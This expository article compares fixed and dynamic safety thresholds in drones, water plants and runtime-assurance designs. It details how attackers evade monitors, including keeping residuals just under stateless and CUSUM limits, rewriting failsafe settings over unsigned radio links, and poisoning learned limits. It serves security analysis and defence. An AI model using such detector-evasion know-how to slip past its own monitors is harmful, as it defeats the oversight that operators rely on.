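# Fixed and dynamic safety thresholds in autonomous systems under attack

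## What a safety trigger is and how an adversary can manipulate it

A safety trigger is a condition that makes an autonomous system stop or hand control to something simpler. A drone flies home when its battery runs low. A water plant closes an inlet valve when a tank is nearly full. A software agent built on a language model pauses when a score for suspicious behaviour climbs too high. The component that checks the condition while the system runs is the runtime monitor, and the behaviour that takes over is the fallback, which engineers keep simple enough to trust. (Runtime assurance is an architecture built around this switch.)

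Most triggers compare a number with a limit, or threshold. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, describes the typical safety monitor as a set of thresholds on the system's state variables, with a fixed tolerance margin. Engineers choose a fixed threshold before deployment and don't change it, while the system recomputes a dynamic threshold during operation. An adversary can study a fixed threshold and plan around it. A dynamic threshold may make this harder, but it also depends on more inputs, such as further sensors, a clock or stored data, which an adversary can also tamper with.

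### The parts of a trigger

A trigger consists of a measured quantity, a threshold, a required duration and a response. One example is the battery trigger in ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot. According to ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe*, the monitor compares the battery voltage with a limit, which is 10.5 volts by default. If the voltage stays below the limit for more than 10 seconds, the drone carries out the response its owner has chosen, such as returning to its launch point or landing. Owners can add a second, lower threshold with a more drastic response.

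The required duration filters out brief dips, such as the sag in voltage when the motors draw a heavy current, but it also delays the response. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual for another open-source autopilot, advises keeping the timeout for a lost remote control short, because the drone keeps flying with the last stick position it received until the timeout expires.

The response determines how early the threshold must trigger it. A multicopter flying at speed *v* and braking at rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. The PX4 developers therefore recommend that an operator who must not cross a boundary set a second boundary at least that far inside it. At 12 metres per second, braking at 3 metres per second squared, the distance is 24 metres, before any allowance for a tailwind.

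A trigger can raise a false alarm by firing when nothing is wrong, or miss a danger by failing to fire when something is. Both errors happen because the monitor can't observe the danger directly. As Ruchkin and colleagues point out, a safety requirement concerns the true distance to an obstacle, while the running system has only an estimate from its sensors and perception software. A more cautious threshold misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms. Requiring the estimate to stay past the threshold for longer before the trigger fires has the opposite effect.

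Requiring several conditions at once also reduces false alarms. In *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework*, Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the autopilot's crash detector from its code. It declares a crash only when all of its conditions have held for two seconds, including a lean of at least 15 degrees and a horizontal speed under 10 metres per second. They suspect that simulation would reveal real crashes that meet only some of these conditions.

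A safety trigger can also respond in stages. In *Monitoring of Clock Synchronization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lisova, Uhlemann and colleagues give each monitored value a low and a high threshold. Mild evidence puts the network into a quarantine state, in which the monitor checks additional indicators, and stronger evidence makes the monitor declare an anomaly.

### One drone, five kinds of threshold

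A hypothetical drone uses 2% of its charge per minute and flies 600 metres per minute in still air. Landing takes one more minute, and the operator wants 10% left after landing. From 600 metres away, the drone needs 2% to fly home, 2% to land and the 10% reserve, so it should turn back at 14%. From 9 kilometres away, it needs 30% to fly home, so it should turn back at 42%.

The simplest trigger is a fixed threshold of 25%. It wastes five and a half minutes of flying time when the drone is near home and fires too late when the drone is far away. Drone pilots are familiar with this problem. AutoQuad's *Failsafe events*, a guidance page for another autopilot, warns that a drone 500 metres away when it reaches its second voltage limit may not have enough charge left to get back.

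A state-dependent threshold comes from a fixed formula applied to the system's present condition. For this drone the formula is

limit = 2% × (distance ÷ 600 m + 1) + 10%.

PX4 has a trigger of this kind. It compares the flight time left in the battery with the time needed to return, including climb, descent and landing, plus a safety margin. Pilots call the point where the two are equal "bingo fuel".

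A scheduled threshold follows a plan computed in advance. The operator might choose 20% by day and 30% at night, when cold weakens the battery. A schedule is a poor fit for a danger that depends on distance. Schedules make more sense where the stakes vary with time. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, a 2016 paper, models the damage from an undetected attack as a function of time and allows a different threshold at each time step.

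A learned threshold changes with data the system gathers during operation. Suppose the drone records the charge it used on each of its last twenty returns, landing included, and sets its limit at the largest figure plus the 10% reserve. If it has worked close to home and used at most 8% on any of those returns, its limit is 18%.

A system with a randomised threshold picks a new limit at random for each flight, here between 20% and 30%, regardless of distance. The purpose is to make the limit hard to predict or to spread the risk. For example, *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) raises the possibility of alternating at random between periods with few false alarms and periods that limit what a hidden attack can do.

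| Threshold | Limit at 600 m | Limit at 9 km | Outcome of a return from 9 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 25% | 25% | Comes down 1.5 km short |
| State-dependent | 14% | 42% | Lands with 10% left |
| Scheduled | 20% by day, 30% at night | 20% by day, 30% at night | 3 km short by day; at night reaches home with nothing left for landing |
| Learned | 18% | 18% | 3.6 km short |
| Randomised | 20–30% | 20–30% | Somewhere between 3 km short and directly over home |

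The table assumes still air and ignores the cold. The example favors the formula because distance is the only danger and nobody is falsifying the distance. Real designs also mix kinds of threshold. For batteries that it measures itself, PX4 calculates the remaining flight time from the charge, the battery's capacity and the average current, so an otherwise fixed formula includes a quantity that the autopilot updates in flight.

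### Four ways to manipulate it

In a stealthy attack, the adversary does harm while keeping the measured quantity where the trigger will not fire, which is just below the limit for most monitors but just above it for a battery. With the fixed 25% limit, an attacker who can send the drone false commands can strand it without falsifying any readings, simply by keeping it flying 9 kilometres out until the battery falls to 26%. At that level the trigger has not fired, but the drone can no longer get home.

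An attacker can use this route against all five kinds of threshold but has to plan differently for each. The attacker can look for something the formula leaves out, such as a headwind on the way back. If the limit follows a schedule, the attacker can strike at the hour when it is loosest, and if the limit is learned, the attacker can track it as it changes. If the limit is drawn at random, an attacker who wants to be certain that the trigger won't fire has to keep the charge above 30%.

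An attacker can change the threshold itself, say from 25% to 5%. Konapalli and colleagues note that ArduPilot accepts changes to its limits and failsafe thresholds by radio, over a protocol in which message signing is optional and often switched off. An attacker who loosens those thresholds can hide a fault or let another attack run longer. Checking that new values are within permitted ranges may not be enough. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, a 2025 paper on PX4, describes pitch settings whose permitted ranges do not account for how the settings affect one another, so a drone can lose control in a gust of wind even when every value is within its range.

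Intruders have done much the same at real water utilities in the US, according to *Defending OT Operations Against Ongoing Pro-Russia Hacktivist Activity* (2024), a report by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners. The intruders turned set points up to their maximum, switched off alarms and changed passwords to lock out the operators. Some tanks overflowed slightly, and most of the utilities switched to manual control and recovered quickly.

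An attacker can rewrite some part of every kind of threshold: the number in a fixed trigger, the reserve or consumption rate in a state-dependent one, the timetable in a scheduled one, the stored limit or update rule in a learned one, and the range of the draw in a randomised one. The other parts of the trigger are just as exposed, so an attacker can also lengthen the required duration or set the response to "none".

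**Corrupting the inputs.** The attacker leaves the limit alone and falsifies what goes into the comparison. For the fixed trigger the only target is the charge reading, and that reading is a target for the other four as well. Dynamic thresholds add targets of their own:

- The state-dependent limit also needs the drone's position and the location of home. A drone that computes its distance as 600 metres when it is really 9 kilometres away will wait until 14%.
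- The scheduled limit needs the right time. Lisova and colleagues explain how an attacker who delays one of the messages that keep networked clocks together can make a device "correct" its clock to a wrong value. The attacker has to keep this up, because the clocks recover once the delays stop.
- The learned limit needs honest history. Feeding a learning monitor data that shift its idea of normal is called poisoning, and a run of artificially cheap return flights would pull this drone's limit down.
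- The randomised limit needs a source of chance that the attacker cannot predict.

Withholding data can work as well as falsifying it. *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024) describes an attack that blocks or delays chosen sensor readings on their way to the flight controller. A missing input can also disable a trigger. The PX4 developers warn that without an estimate of remaining flight time, the distance-aware return never fires and the operator gets no message. Only the fixed battery levels then protect the drone.

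Many systems guard against false readings by checking the residual, the difference between a sensor's reading and the value predicted by a model of the system. That check has a threshold too, and an attacker can stay under it. Konapalli and colleagues show mathematically how a slowly growing error in satellite positioning can stay within the detection limits while making a drone's estimate of its position steadily less accurate.

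In a forced stop, the attacker makes the trigger fire to deny the use of the system. A false charge reading below 20% fires the fixed, scheduled and randomised triggers wherever the drone is. For the state-dependent trigger, the attacker can instead make home look further away. The attacker can also raise the scheduled limit by moving the clock forward to night, and the learned limit by artificially increasing the battery use of a few return flights.

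A false alarm can also leave a system unprotected in a later, real emergency. *Critically Low Battery*, by the drone manufacturer Inspired Flight Technologies, describes how the company's aircraft returns automatically at 15% charge. The pilot can override this return, but the aircraft will not start it a second time. If an attacker provoked one false alarm early in a flight and the pilot sensibly overrode it, the drone would not return automatically when the battery really did run down.

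### What the attacker knows

Security analysts usually assume that the attacker knows the threshold. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues) goes further and assumes that the attacker knows the plant model, the statistical test and the limits. If the defender tightens a limit, this attacker designs a new attack that stays within it. The usual assumption changes slightly when the threshold is randomised. *Feasibility of Randomized Detector Tuning for Attack Impact Mitigation* (Anand, Hassan and Sandberg, 2025) assumes that the attacker knows the values between which the defender switches.

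For drones, it is realistic to assume that the attacker knows the threshold. ArduPilot's 10.5-volt threshold and Inspired Flight's 15% threshold are on public web pages. The attacker in *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* has full access to a copy of the victim's hardware, which anyone can get by buying the same model. The assumption also follows an old security engineering principle called open design, which Shostack quotes in *Friday Star Wars*: protection should depend on a key or password that is easy to guard, and never on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism, since nobody can keep a widely distributed system secret. The principle has critics. One commentator at CERIAS, Purdue University's centre for information security, accepted that obscurity works in many cases but still advised operators not to make it their primary protection.

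Many real attackers know far less. CISA's later advisory, *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure*, describes groups that try to change the upper and lower limits of plant equipment but often misunderstand the process they are disrupting. Results against a fully informed attacker are therefore best read as a worst case. A defence that only confuses ill-informed attackers has some value, but it fails once an attacker learns how the system works.

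The share of attacks caught, which is the usual score for a monitor, is also uninformative against an informed attacker. If every attack is built to stay within the limit, the share is zero whatever the limit is. Urbina and colleagues propose measuring how far an undetected attacker can push the system per unit of time, and comparing that with the average time between false alarms. They prefer this average to a false-alarm rate because the meaning of a rate depends on how often the monitor checks. At a rate of 0.1%, a monitor that checks every second gives a false alarm about every 17 minutes, and one that checks every hour gives one about every six weeks. Their measure is best suited to stealthy attacks. When an attacker forces a stop, the alarm itself is the harm, so it has to be counted separately.

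Holding false alarms equal matters because any defender can improve security by setting a more cautious threshold. A fixed limit of 42% would bring the drone home from 9 kilometres as reliably as the formula does, but it would also send a drone working 600 metres from home back 14 minutes early on every flight, even when nothing was wrong. The fair test is therefore whether recomputing the threshold reduces the harm an attacker can do, compared with a well-chosen fixed threshold that has the same rate of false alarms.

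## How attackers exploit fixed thresholds

An attacker can defeat a fixed threshold by staying just below it or by changing it. Staying below it is slow, because each false reading must be small enough to pass and the errors have to add up before a tank overflows or a drone ends up far off course. How far they can add up often depends less on the threshold's value than on the test the monitor runs, the physics of the system and how long the attacker can continue. Changing the threshold is faster but requires access to the system's settings.

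### Two ways to test a residual

A hypothetical water tank has a sensor that reports the level once a second. A monitor tracks which valves are open, so it can predict each reading by adding the expected inflow to the previous one and subtracting the expected outflow. In second *k*, the residual is r(k) = y(k) − ŷ(k), where *y* is the reading and *ŷ* the prediction. Even when the tank is working normally, the residual is rarely zero, because sensors are noisy and models are approximate. The monitor therefore needs a rule for deciding when a residual is too large.

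A stateless test compares each residual with a threshold τ and raises an alarm when |r(k)| > τ. It keeps no memory of earlier residuals. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total S that starts at zero:

S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − δ)

The detector raises an alarm when the running total S exceeds the threshold τ, then resets S to zero. It subtracts an allowance δ from the size of each residual before adding the result to S. Engineers set δ slightly above the average size of a normal residual so that ordinary noise does not accumulate. An error slightly larger than δ, repeated every second, makes S climb. Although S changes during operation, τ and δ do not, so the threshold is still fixed.

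According to *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation*, ArduPilot switches to landing when the residuals of its position and motion estimate stay above a threshold for more than one second. The duration requirement makes this trigger ignore large errors that are brief. Unlike the cumulative sum, it also misses small errors that persist, so an error that stays below the threshold can last for the whole flight without triggering a landing.

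### The attacker's best undetected move

Suppose an attacker controls the level sensor and wants the tank to overflow. The attacker reports a level lower than the true one to keep the inlet valve open. The monitor predicts each reading from the last reported one, so each false reading becomes the starting point for the next prediction. The gap between the true and reported levels is therefore the sum of all the residuals so far, and the attacker tries to make it as large as possible without triggering an alarm.

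The stateless test applies its limit, τ, to each second separately. An attacker can therefore hide the most by keeping the residual at exactly τ every time, which adds up to nτ after n steps.

Against the cumulative test, the definition of S gives |r(k)| ≤ S(k+1) − S(k) + δ at every step. Adding this up over n steps, from a starting total of zero, gives

total drift ≤ S(n) + nδ ≤ τ + nδ.

The attacker can reach this bound by making the first residual τ + δ and every later residual exactly δ. The first residual raises the total to the threshold, and the later ones keep it there.

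With τ = 0.05 metres and δ = 0.002 metres, an attack of 100 steps can cause a total deviation of up to 100 × 0.05 = 5 metres without triggering the stateless test, but only 0.05 + 100 × 0.002 = 0.25 metres without triggering the cumulative one.

That twentyfold difference overstates the advantage of the cumulative test, because the same τ produces different numbers of false alarms in the two tests. An allowance of 2 millimetres only makes sense if the average noise is smaller than that. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres, which gives an average size of 1.6 millimetres. A stateless limit of 50 millimetres is then 25 standard deviations away, so the defender can lower it a long way and still get few false alarms. At 7.8 millimetres it would raise one false alarm every 170 minutes on average, and an attacker could hide 0.78 metres in 100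 seconds, which is still three times what the cumulative test allows.

| Test | Average time between false alarms | Hidden after 100 seconds | Hidden after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless, τ = 50 mm | Practically never | 5 m | 50 m |
| Stateless, τ = 7.8 mm | 170 minutes | 0.78 m | 7.8 m |
| Stateless, τ = 3.9 mm | 19 seconds | 0.39 m | 3.9 m |
| Cumulative, τ = 50 mm, δ = 2 mm | Practically never | 0.25 m | 2.05 m |

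The larger figures are only the result of arithmetic, since a real tank would have overflowed long before reaching them. The last column shows that the cumulative test slows the attacker but does not limit how far the attack can eventually go.

The attacker also needs to know the running total, S, to make the opening jump. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, consider this a built-in advantage of the cumulative test, because S is never sent over the network and an outsider would need the complete history of readings to reconstruct it. The advantage is small, though, because a residual of δ never raises S, whatever S was when the attack began. An attacker who doesn't know S can skip the jump and still hide 0.20 metres in 100 seconds, compared with 0.25 metres with the jump.

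### Measuring what an undetected attacker can do

Urbina and colleagues compared the two tests using their measure, which sets the deviation an undetected attack can cause against the time between false alarms. Their experiments on water acidity also show that the share of attacks caught can be misleading. In their room-sized water treatment plant, a controller starts an acid pump when the pH rises above 7.05 and stops it when the pH falls below 6.95. Below a pH of 5, the acid damages membranes and pipes. The researchers began with ordinary attacks and a simple linear model of the process, with both tests set to a false-alarm probability of 1%. Both tests raised an alarm when the researchers faked a high pH reading, but only the cumulative test did when they kept the pump running while its status signal showed it was off. The cumulative test also easily caught several random attacks, so it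 had a perfect score on the share of attacks caught.

Then they let the attacker adapt. With the cumulative test in place and a more elaborate linear model in the monitor, the attacker could push the pH below 5 in less than 3 minutes without raising an alarm. With their best nonlinear model, the same attack took more than 5 minutes, because a better prediction leaves less unexplained variation for an attacker to hide in. But they found no setting that kept the pH above 5 indefinitely.

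The result for the water tank was more encouraging. The plant's controller fills a tank from 0.5 metres and closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. To cause an overflow, the attacker therefore has to hide 0.3 metres of water before the inlet closes, which at a steady rate means making the reported level rise no more than half as fast as the real one. Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes each. With the stateless test, an attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so small that false alarms became frequent. With the cumulative test, a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes prevented the spill.

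The figure of 170 minutes is rough because it is based on about three false alarms in eight hours of operation without attacks. Each attack also ended when the reported level reached 0.8 metres, so the experiment's limit on what an attacker can hide applies to a single filling and doesn't cover longer attacks.

Urbina and colleagues recorded network traffic at a large working water facility in the US, with more than 100 controllers, and calculated what ten-minute attacks could do to the recorded signals. The cumulative test again left attackers less room to alter a signal undetected than the stateless test did. Predicting a signal from a second, closely correlated signal reduced that room further, if the attacker had compromised only one of the two. In a simulated power grid, the cumulative test also limited attackers more, except at thresholds so low that a false alarm came every few seconds.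 Most of the earlier work they surveyed had nevertheless used stateless tests.

The grid simulation also showed that the controller's design, as well as the threshold, can limit an attacker. An attacker who controlled the equipment that adjusts power generation tried to push the grid's frequency away from 60 hertz. The attacker could keep the frequency off target when the controller responded only to the present error, but a controller that also responded to the accumulated error gradually brought it back to 60 hertz. The temporary deviation could still be serious, because a sudden change of more than 0.5 hertz can damage generators. Falsified sensor readings did the same lasting harm with either controller, because a controller cannot correct an error that doesn't appear in its readings.

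### Longer attacks

In the tank, errors add up forever because water stays where it is. Many systems behave differently: a heated room drifts back towards its normal temperature, while a balancing robot falls over faster the further it leans. A simple equation covers all three cases. If the attacker adds an error *a* at each step, and a fraction *f* of the existing error carries over to the next step, then

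e(k+1) = f × e(k) + a.

When f is less than 1, the error levels off at a/(1 − f). With f = 0.9, for example, an attacker who adds a = 7.8 millimetres per step causes a lasting error of 78 millimetres, and one who adds 2 millimetres causes a lasting error of 20. When f equals 1, as in the tank, the error grows linearly, and when f is greater than 1, it grows exponentially.

Murguia and Ruths proved the general version for systems with many variables, assuming an attacker who can read and falsify every sensor. Under either test, the error from an undetected attack has an upper bound if the system is stable by itself, but can grow without limit if it is unstable. An autonomous system that needs constant correction to stay upright or on course is therefore much more exposed than a stable one, even if its monitor has the same false-alarm rate.

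Their analysis also shows that in a long attack on a stable system, the cumulative test's allowance determines the lasting error, because the attacker can use it again at every step. The threshold τ affects only the size of the opening jump, and the effect of that jump fades. With f = 0.9, less than 1% of it is left after 50 steps.

This makes the advantage of the cumulative test smaller than the tank example suggests. Murguia and Ruths simulated a chemical reactor with both tests set to raise a false alarm on 2% of all checks. In the long run, the stateless test allowed an error only 1.28 times as large as the cumulative one did. They had chosen an allowance of 6 and a threshold of 4.1; with an allowance below 3, noise alone would set off the test. They also list an alternative with nearly the same false-alarm rate, which has an allowance of 3.15 and a threshold of 12.3. By their formula,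 this alternative would raise that ratio to about 1.77. Although its threshold is three times as high, it protects the system better against a long attack, but it allows a larger opening jump. The cumulative test's advantage also grows when false alarms have to be rarer, because the stateless limit must then rise while the allowance can stay the same.

The timing of an attack can matter as much as its length. In *Optimization-based attack against control systems with CUSUM-based anomaly detection*, Gualandi, Maggio and Papadopoulos simulated a weight on a spring with very little friction. Earlier researchers had considered an exponentially growing false reading the most damaging pattern. Gualandi and colleagues instead had a computer search for the most damaging undetected sequence of false readings, for attacks of up to 550 steps, or 27.5 seconds.

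For attacks shorter than 60 steps, the old pattern was as good as the best one found. Beyond that, the old pattern lost its effect, while the optimised attacks did more harm the longer they lasted, and the difference reached orders of magnitude. The simulation had no noise and an allowance of zero, so the attacker had a fixed total of residual to use over the whole attack. The optimised attacks applied it in time with the spring's natural rhythm, much as small, well-timed pushes make a swing go higher. The bound for the tank, τ + nδ, limits the errors that the attacker puts into the readings, but not how far a badly damped machine moves in response.

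One of the two optimised attacks in this study relied on large individual residuals. A stateless test running alongside the cumulative one would have caught it after 2.3 seconds. The other attack stayed well below the stateless limit but did less damage. Running both tests therefore narrows the attacker's options, and it adds almost no computation if the monitor already calculates the residual.

Recent work on drones suggests that these weaknesses extend beyond simulated springs and tanks. *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* reports experiments in which interfering with the settings of motion sensors sent drones more than 30 metres off course or crashed them, and published anomaly detectors did not detect the attacks.

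### Why a lower or moving limit leaves room

Lowering a limit reduces the drift an attacker can hide roughly in proportion, but it increases false alarms far faster. In the table above, halving the stateless limit from 7.8 to 3.9 millimetres halves the hidden drift but raises the false alarm rate from one every 170 minutes to one every 19 seconds. Operators would not tolerate that rate for long, and an autonomous system that stopped for each alarm would not be useful.

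Gualandi and Papadopoulos, in *Worst-Case Impact Assessment of Multi-Alarm Stealth Attacks Against Control Systems*, measured this trade-off on another simulated spring system monitored by a cumulative test. They compared the harm from the worst undetected attack with the harm from the worst attack on the same system without a monitor. To cut the harm to 10% of the unmonitored level, they had to accept a false alarm about every 3 seconds. With one every 7.5 seconds, the attacker could still do about a fifth of the unmonitored harm. These figures are specific to this system and to short attacks, but they show how often a tight limit can trigger false alarms.

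Frequent false alarms also give the attacker somewhere to hide. If a monitor fires every few seconds, nobody can treat each alarm as an attack, so the defender has to count alarms and look for an unusual number. In one of their simulations, about 11 alarms were normal in a window of 16.5 seconds, and the defender accepted anything from 10 to 12. The attacker could now exceed the limit ten times without standing out. This raised the final displacement from 14.4 to 15.45. The gain is modest, but it means that an attack which never crosses the threshold is no longer the worst case. (In this setting an attack that raised no alarms at all would look suspicious.)

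Moving the limit does not remove the room either, as long as the attacker can follow it. If the stateless limit at step k is τ(k), the best undetected move is a residual of τ(k), and the total drift is

τ(1) + τ(2) + … + τ(n).

If an attacker can predict how the limit changes, the amount they can hide depends only on its average. A limit that alternates between 5.8 and 9.8 millimetres lets the attacker hide 0.78 metres in 100 seconds, the same as a fixed limit of 7.8 millimetres. However, under the same noise as before, false alarms occur about every nine minutes instead of every 170, because the lower limit adds far more of them than the higher one removes. Changing the limit on a timetable or in another predictable pattern therefore makes the defence worse against an attacker who anticipates the changes.

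A moving threshold helps when it follows a real change in the system. Suppose a pump runs half the time and, while running, doubles the noise from 2 to 4 millimetres. Because a fixed threshold has to allow for the noisy periods, it must be 14.9 millimetres to give one false alarm every 170 minutes. A threshold that follows the noise can give the same rate of false alarms at 7.8 millimetres while the pump is off and 15.6 while it is on. An attacker who strikes for equal periods with the pump on and off can then hide 1.17 metres in 100 seconds, about a fifth less than the 1.49 metres possible under the fixed threshold. But an attacker who strikes only while the pump is running can hide 1.56 metres, slightly more than the fixed threshold allows.

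Changing τ over time helps even less with the cumulative test. The drift after n steps is at most τ(n) + nδ, so changing the threshold affects only the first term, which the attacker can use once. To reduce the drift in a long attack, the defender has to lower δ, but if δ falls below the average noise, the total rises even without an attack and causes false alarms.

### Rewriting the limit

Instead of staying within a fixed threshold, an attacker can change it if the drone accepts new failsafe thresholds from unsigned radio messages, as many ArduPilot drones do.

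An attacker can leave a threshold unchanged and instead alter the settings of the model used to compute the residual. Konapalli and colleagues point out that ArduPilot's estimator has adjustable values for how much noise to assume in each sensor. If an attacker raises the assumed noise of the accelerometer, the autopilot gives less weight to that sensor's measurements and more to its own predictions. This changes the residual that is compared with the threshold, but an operator who checks only the list of failsafe thresholds would find nothing wrong. Konapalli and colleagues derived these effects from the code and the control equations, and they leave measuring their size to future work.

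PX4's pitch settings can be dangerous in combination even when each is within its permitted range. The maximum pitch rate, which limits how fast the nose may tip up or down, is 220 degrees per second by default and can be set as high as 1,800. According to *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, earlier researchers found that a maximum of 221, just one above the default, was enough to crash the drone when two other pitch settings were high.

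Industrial plants usually have stronger protection because they put their most important triggers in separate safety controllers. These read their own sensors and shut the plant down when a pressure or temperature passes a fixed limit, whatever the main control system is doing. In 2017, attackers broke into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malware that became known as Triton. It was built specifically for Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers and could change the program inside them. An attacker with that ability can force a shutdown, or can disable one or change its limit so that the controller doesn't stop the plant during a later attack on the process.

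Some of the controllers detected an inconsistency between their redundant processors, went into their safe state and shut the plant down. The security company FireEye, whose Mandiant team investigated the incident, judged that the attackers had probably caused the shutdown by accident while working towards an attack that could do physical damage. A check on the health of the controller saved the plant, rather than any of its limits on temperature or pressure. Those limits were part of the controller's program, so they could be trusted only if the program could.

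### What recomputing the limit can and cannot repair

Recomputing a threshold reverses tampering with its stored value. If an attacker changes the example drone's limit at 9 kilometres from 42% to 5%, the next calculation restores it a moment later. A fixed threshold is not corrected automatically unless the system regularly reloads it from a protected copy, which is easy to arrange.

But if the attacker changes a setting in the formula, every recalculated limit will be wrong. With a consumption rate of 0.2% per minute instead of 2%, the drone calculates that the 16 minutes it needs to fly home and land, plus the reserve, require only 0.2% × 16 + 10% = 13.2%. The limit will still rise and fall with distance, as it should. An operator who knows that a fixed limit should be 25% can immediately see that 5% is wrong, but to see that 13.2% is wrong, they would have to know what the formula should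 have produced.

To secure a fixed threshold, designers have to protect one number and the code that uses it, rather than the formula and all the settings behind a dynamic threshold. They can also store the fixed number in memory that no message can change. They can do the same with a dynamic threshold's formula and many of its settings, but not with the threshold itself.

The most basic defence is to have the autopilot accept new settings only with a valid cryptographic signature, which stops an outsider with a radio from changing them. Signing does not stop an attacker who has taken over the ground station, because that attacker's commands carry valid signatures.

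*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* deals with that stronger attacker. It puts a monitor in front of the flight software to check every command against rules that can involve several settings at once and the drone's state. It also isolates the flight software and the monitor from the network software, so an attacker who breaks into the network software cannot bypass the monitor. In simulation, the monitor detected all three attacks in the study: an unsafe combination of pitch settings, a parachute release during a climb, and a mission upload with the wrong number of waypoints.

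The checks added only about a quarter of a millisecond to each message. Isolation added more delay, especially on PX4, where the average delay with both defences rose from 1.0 to 6.9 milliseconds, compared with a rise from 3.4 to 4.1 on ArduPilot. Both needed roughly 46 megabytes of extra memory. The drone remained controllable in all cases, but nobody had yet flown the design on real hardware.

Joint checks work only if their rules are sound. The example rule for the pitch settings limits the maximum pitch rate to a weighted product of three other settings. One of those is zero by default, so the rule would prevent the drone from pitching at all. The rule also allows a higher pitch rate when the other settings are higher, even though high values of two of them made 221 degrees per second dangerous. A usable rule would need a better formula and extensive testing. Strict rules can also interfere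 in an emergency, for example when a skilled pilot wants to release the parachute early to avoid a head-on collision.

Physical locks avoid the problem of forged and stolen signatures. The Triconex controllers have a key switch that must be in the "program" position before anyone can load new logic over the network. At the Saudi plant, the switch had been left in that position during normal operation. Locking it would have stopped this route of attack, but engineers also need to make legitimate changes, and they may forget to turn the key back after each one. A limit that engineers must often adjust by hand is therefore harder to keep locked. A formula that adapts by itself can have an advantage if engineers can lock the formula and its settings and leave them alone.

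Even a well-protected threshold depends on the processor that compares readings against it. Hsiao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Glitch in the Sky* that a hardware fault can suppress PX4's failsafe response whatever the threshold is, although the emergency landing for a nearly empty battery still took place in their flight simulation.

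## Thresholds computed from the system's present state

Many attacks on a fixed threshold succeed because the right limit depends on something the threshold leaves out. A fast vehicle needs more room to stop than a slow one, so an attacker who controls the speed can make a reasonable distance limit unsafe without changing the limit or tampering with any sensor. A state-dependent threshold is calculated from the missing quantity, in this case speed. The most carefully developed formulas come from runtime assurance, where the limit marks the last moment at which the fallback can still keep the system safe.

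### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

Engineers turned to runtime assurance because they cannot verify many modern controllers in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of commercial aviation, where a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only if it is expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No test programme could include enough flight hours to demonstrate that rate, and neural networks are often too complex for a mathematical proof. Runtime assurance leaves the complex controller unverified and puts a verified safety mechanism between it and the machine.

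The classic example is the Simplex architecture, which *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) traces to Seto, Sha and colleagues. An untrusted controller, such as a neural network or a human pilot, normally runs the system until a monitor triggers a switch to a verified fallback.

Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update control software while the equipment was running (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). Designers later adapted it to security. The fallback has to differ from the main controller because identical copies can share a design fault (*Synergistic Simplex*, 2026). In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) use Simplex as the runtime layer in their plan for vehicles and robots that contain large AI models. An aviation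 standard for drones describes the same kind of design.

If the monitor, the switch and the fallback work as designed, and the monitor's readings are true, the system stays safe whatever commands the untrusted controller sends. Designers usually have bugs and poor training in mind, but this guarantee also holds when an attacker has taken over the controller.

### Safe, recoverable and trigger sets

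The safe set contains every condition in which the harm has not yet happened. For a car driving towards a wall, that means every combination of position and speed in which the car has not hit the wall. The recoverable set is smaller: it contains the conditions from which the fallback can keep the car in the safe set from then on. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It is still in the safe set, but no amount of braking can save it. (Their own names for these two sets are "constraint set" and "safe set".)

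The trigger set contains the conditions in which the monitor hands control to the fallback. It has to begin inside the recoverable set, because the monitor checks only at intervals and the fallback takes time to act. If the monitor triggered at the edge of the safe set, the car would start braking as it touched the wall, and even triggering at the edge of the recoverable set would be too late by one reaction time.

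The fallback must also end in a state that the vehicle can maintain. For a car, this can be a stop at the roadside. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its designers may choose a circle that it can keep flying without hitting anything.

Engineers can find the recoverable set in two ways. They can calculate its boundary in advance, so the monitor only has to make a quick comparison, but this calculation becomes very hard for complicated systems. Or the monitor can repeatedly simulate the fallback from the present state and fire when the simulated path comes too close to an unsafe state. Simulation copes better with changing surroundings, but noise and model errors distort the result more the further ahead it runs.

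### A vehicle approaching an obstacle

A hypothetical warehouse vehicle drives towards a stationary obstacle at speed *v*. The brakes engage a time *t* after the vehicle reaches the limit, and then slow it at rate *a*. It covers *v* × *t* before braking starts and *v*²/(2*a*) while braking, so the monitor needs

limit = *v* × *t* + *v*²/(2*a*).

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the limit at 1 metre per second is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 metres. At 3 metres per second it is 1.5 + 2.25 = 3.75 metres, five times as long.

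A fixed limit of 2 metres gives the vehicle exactly enough room to stop at 2 metres per second. At 1 metre per second, the vehicle stops 1.25 metres short of the obstacle, which wastes space but does no damage. At 3 metres per second, it covers 1.5 metres before it begins to brake, has half a metre left to slow down, and hits the obstacle at 2.6 metres per second.
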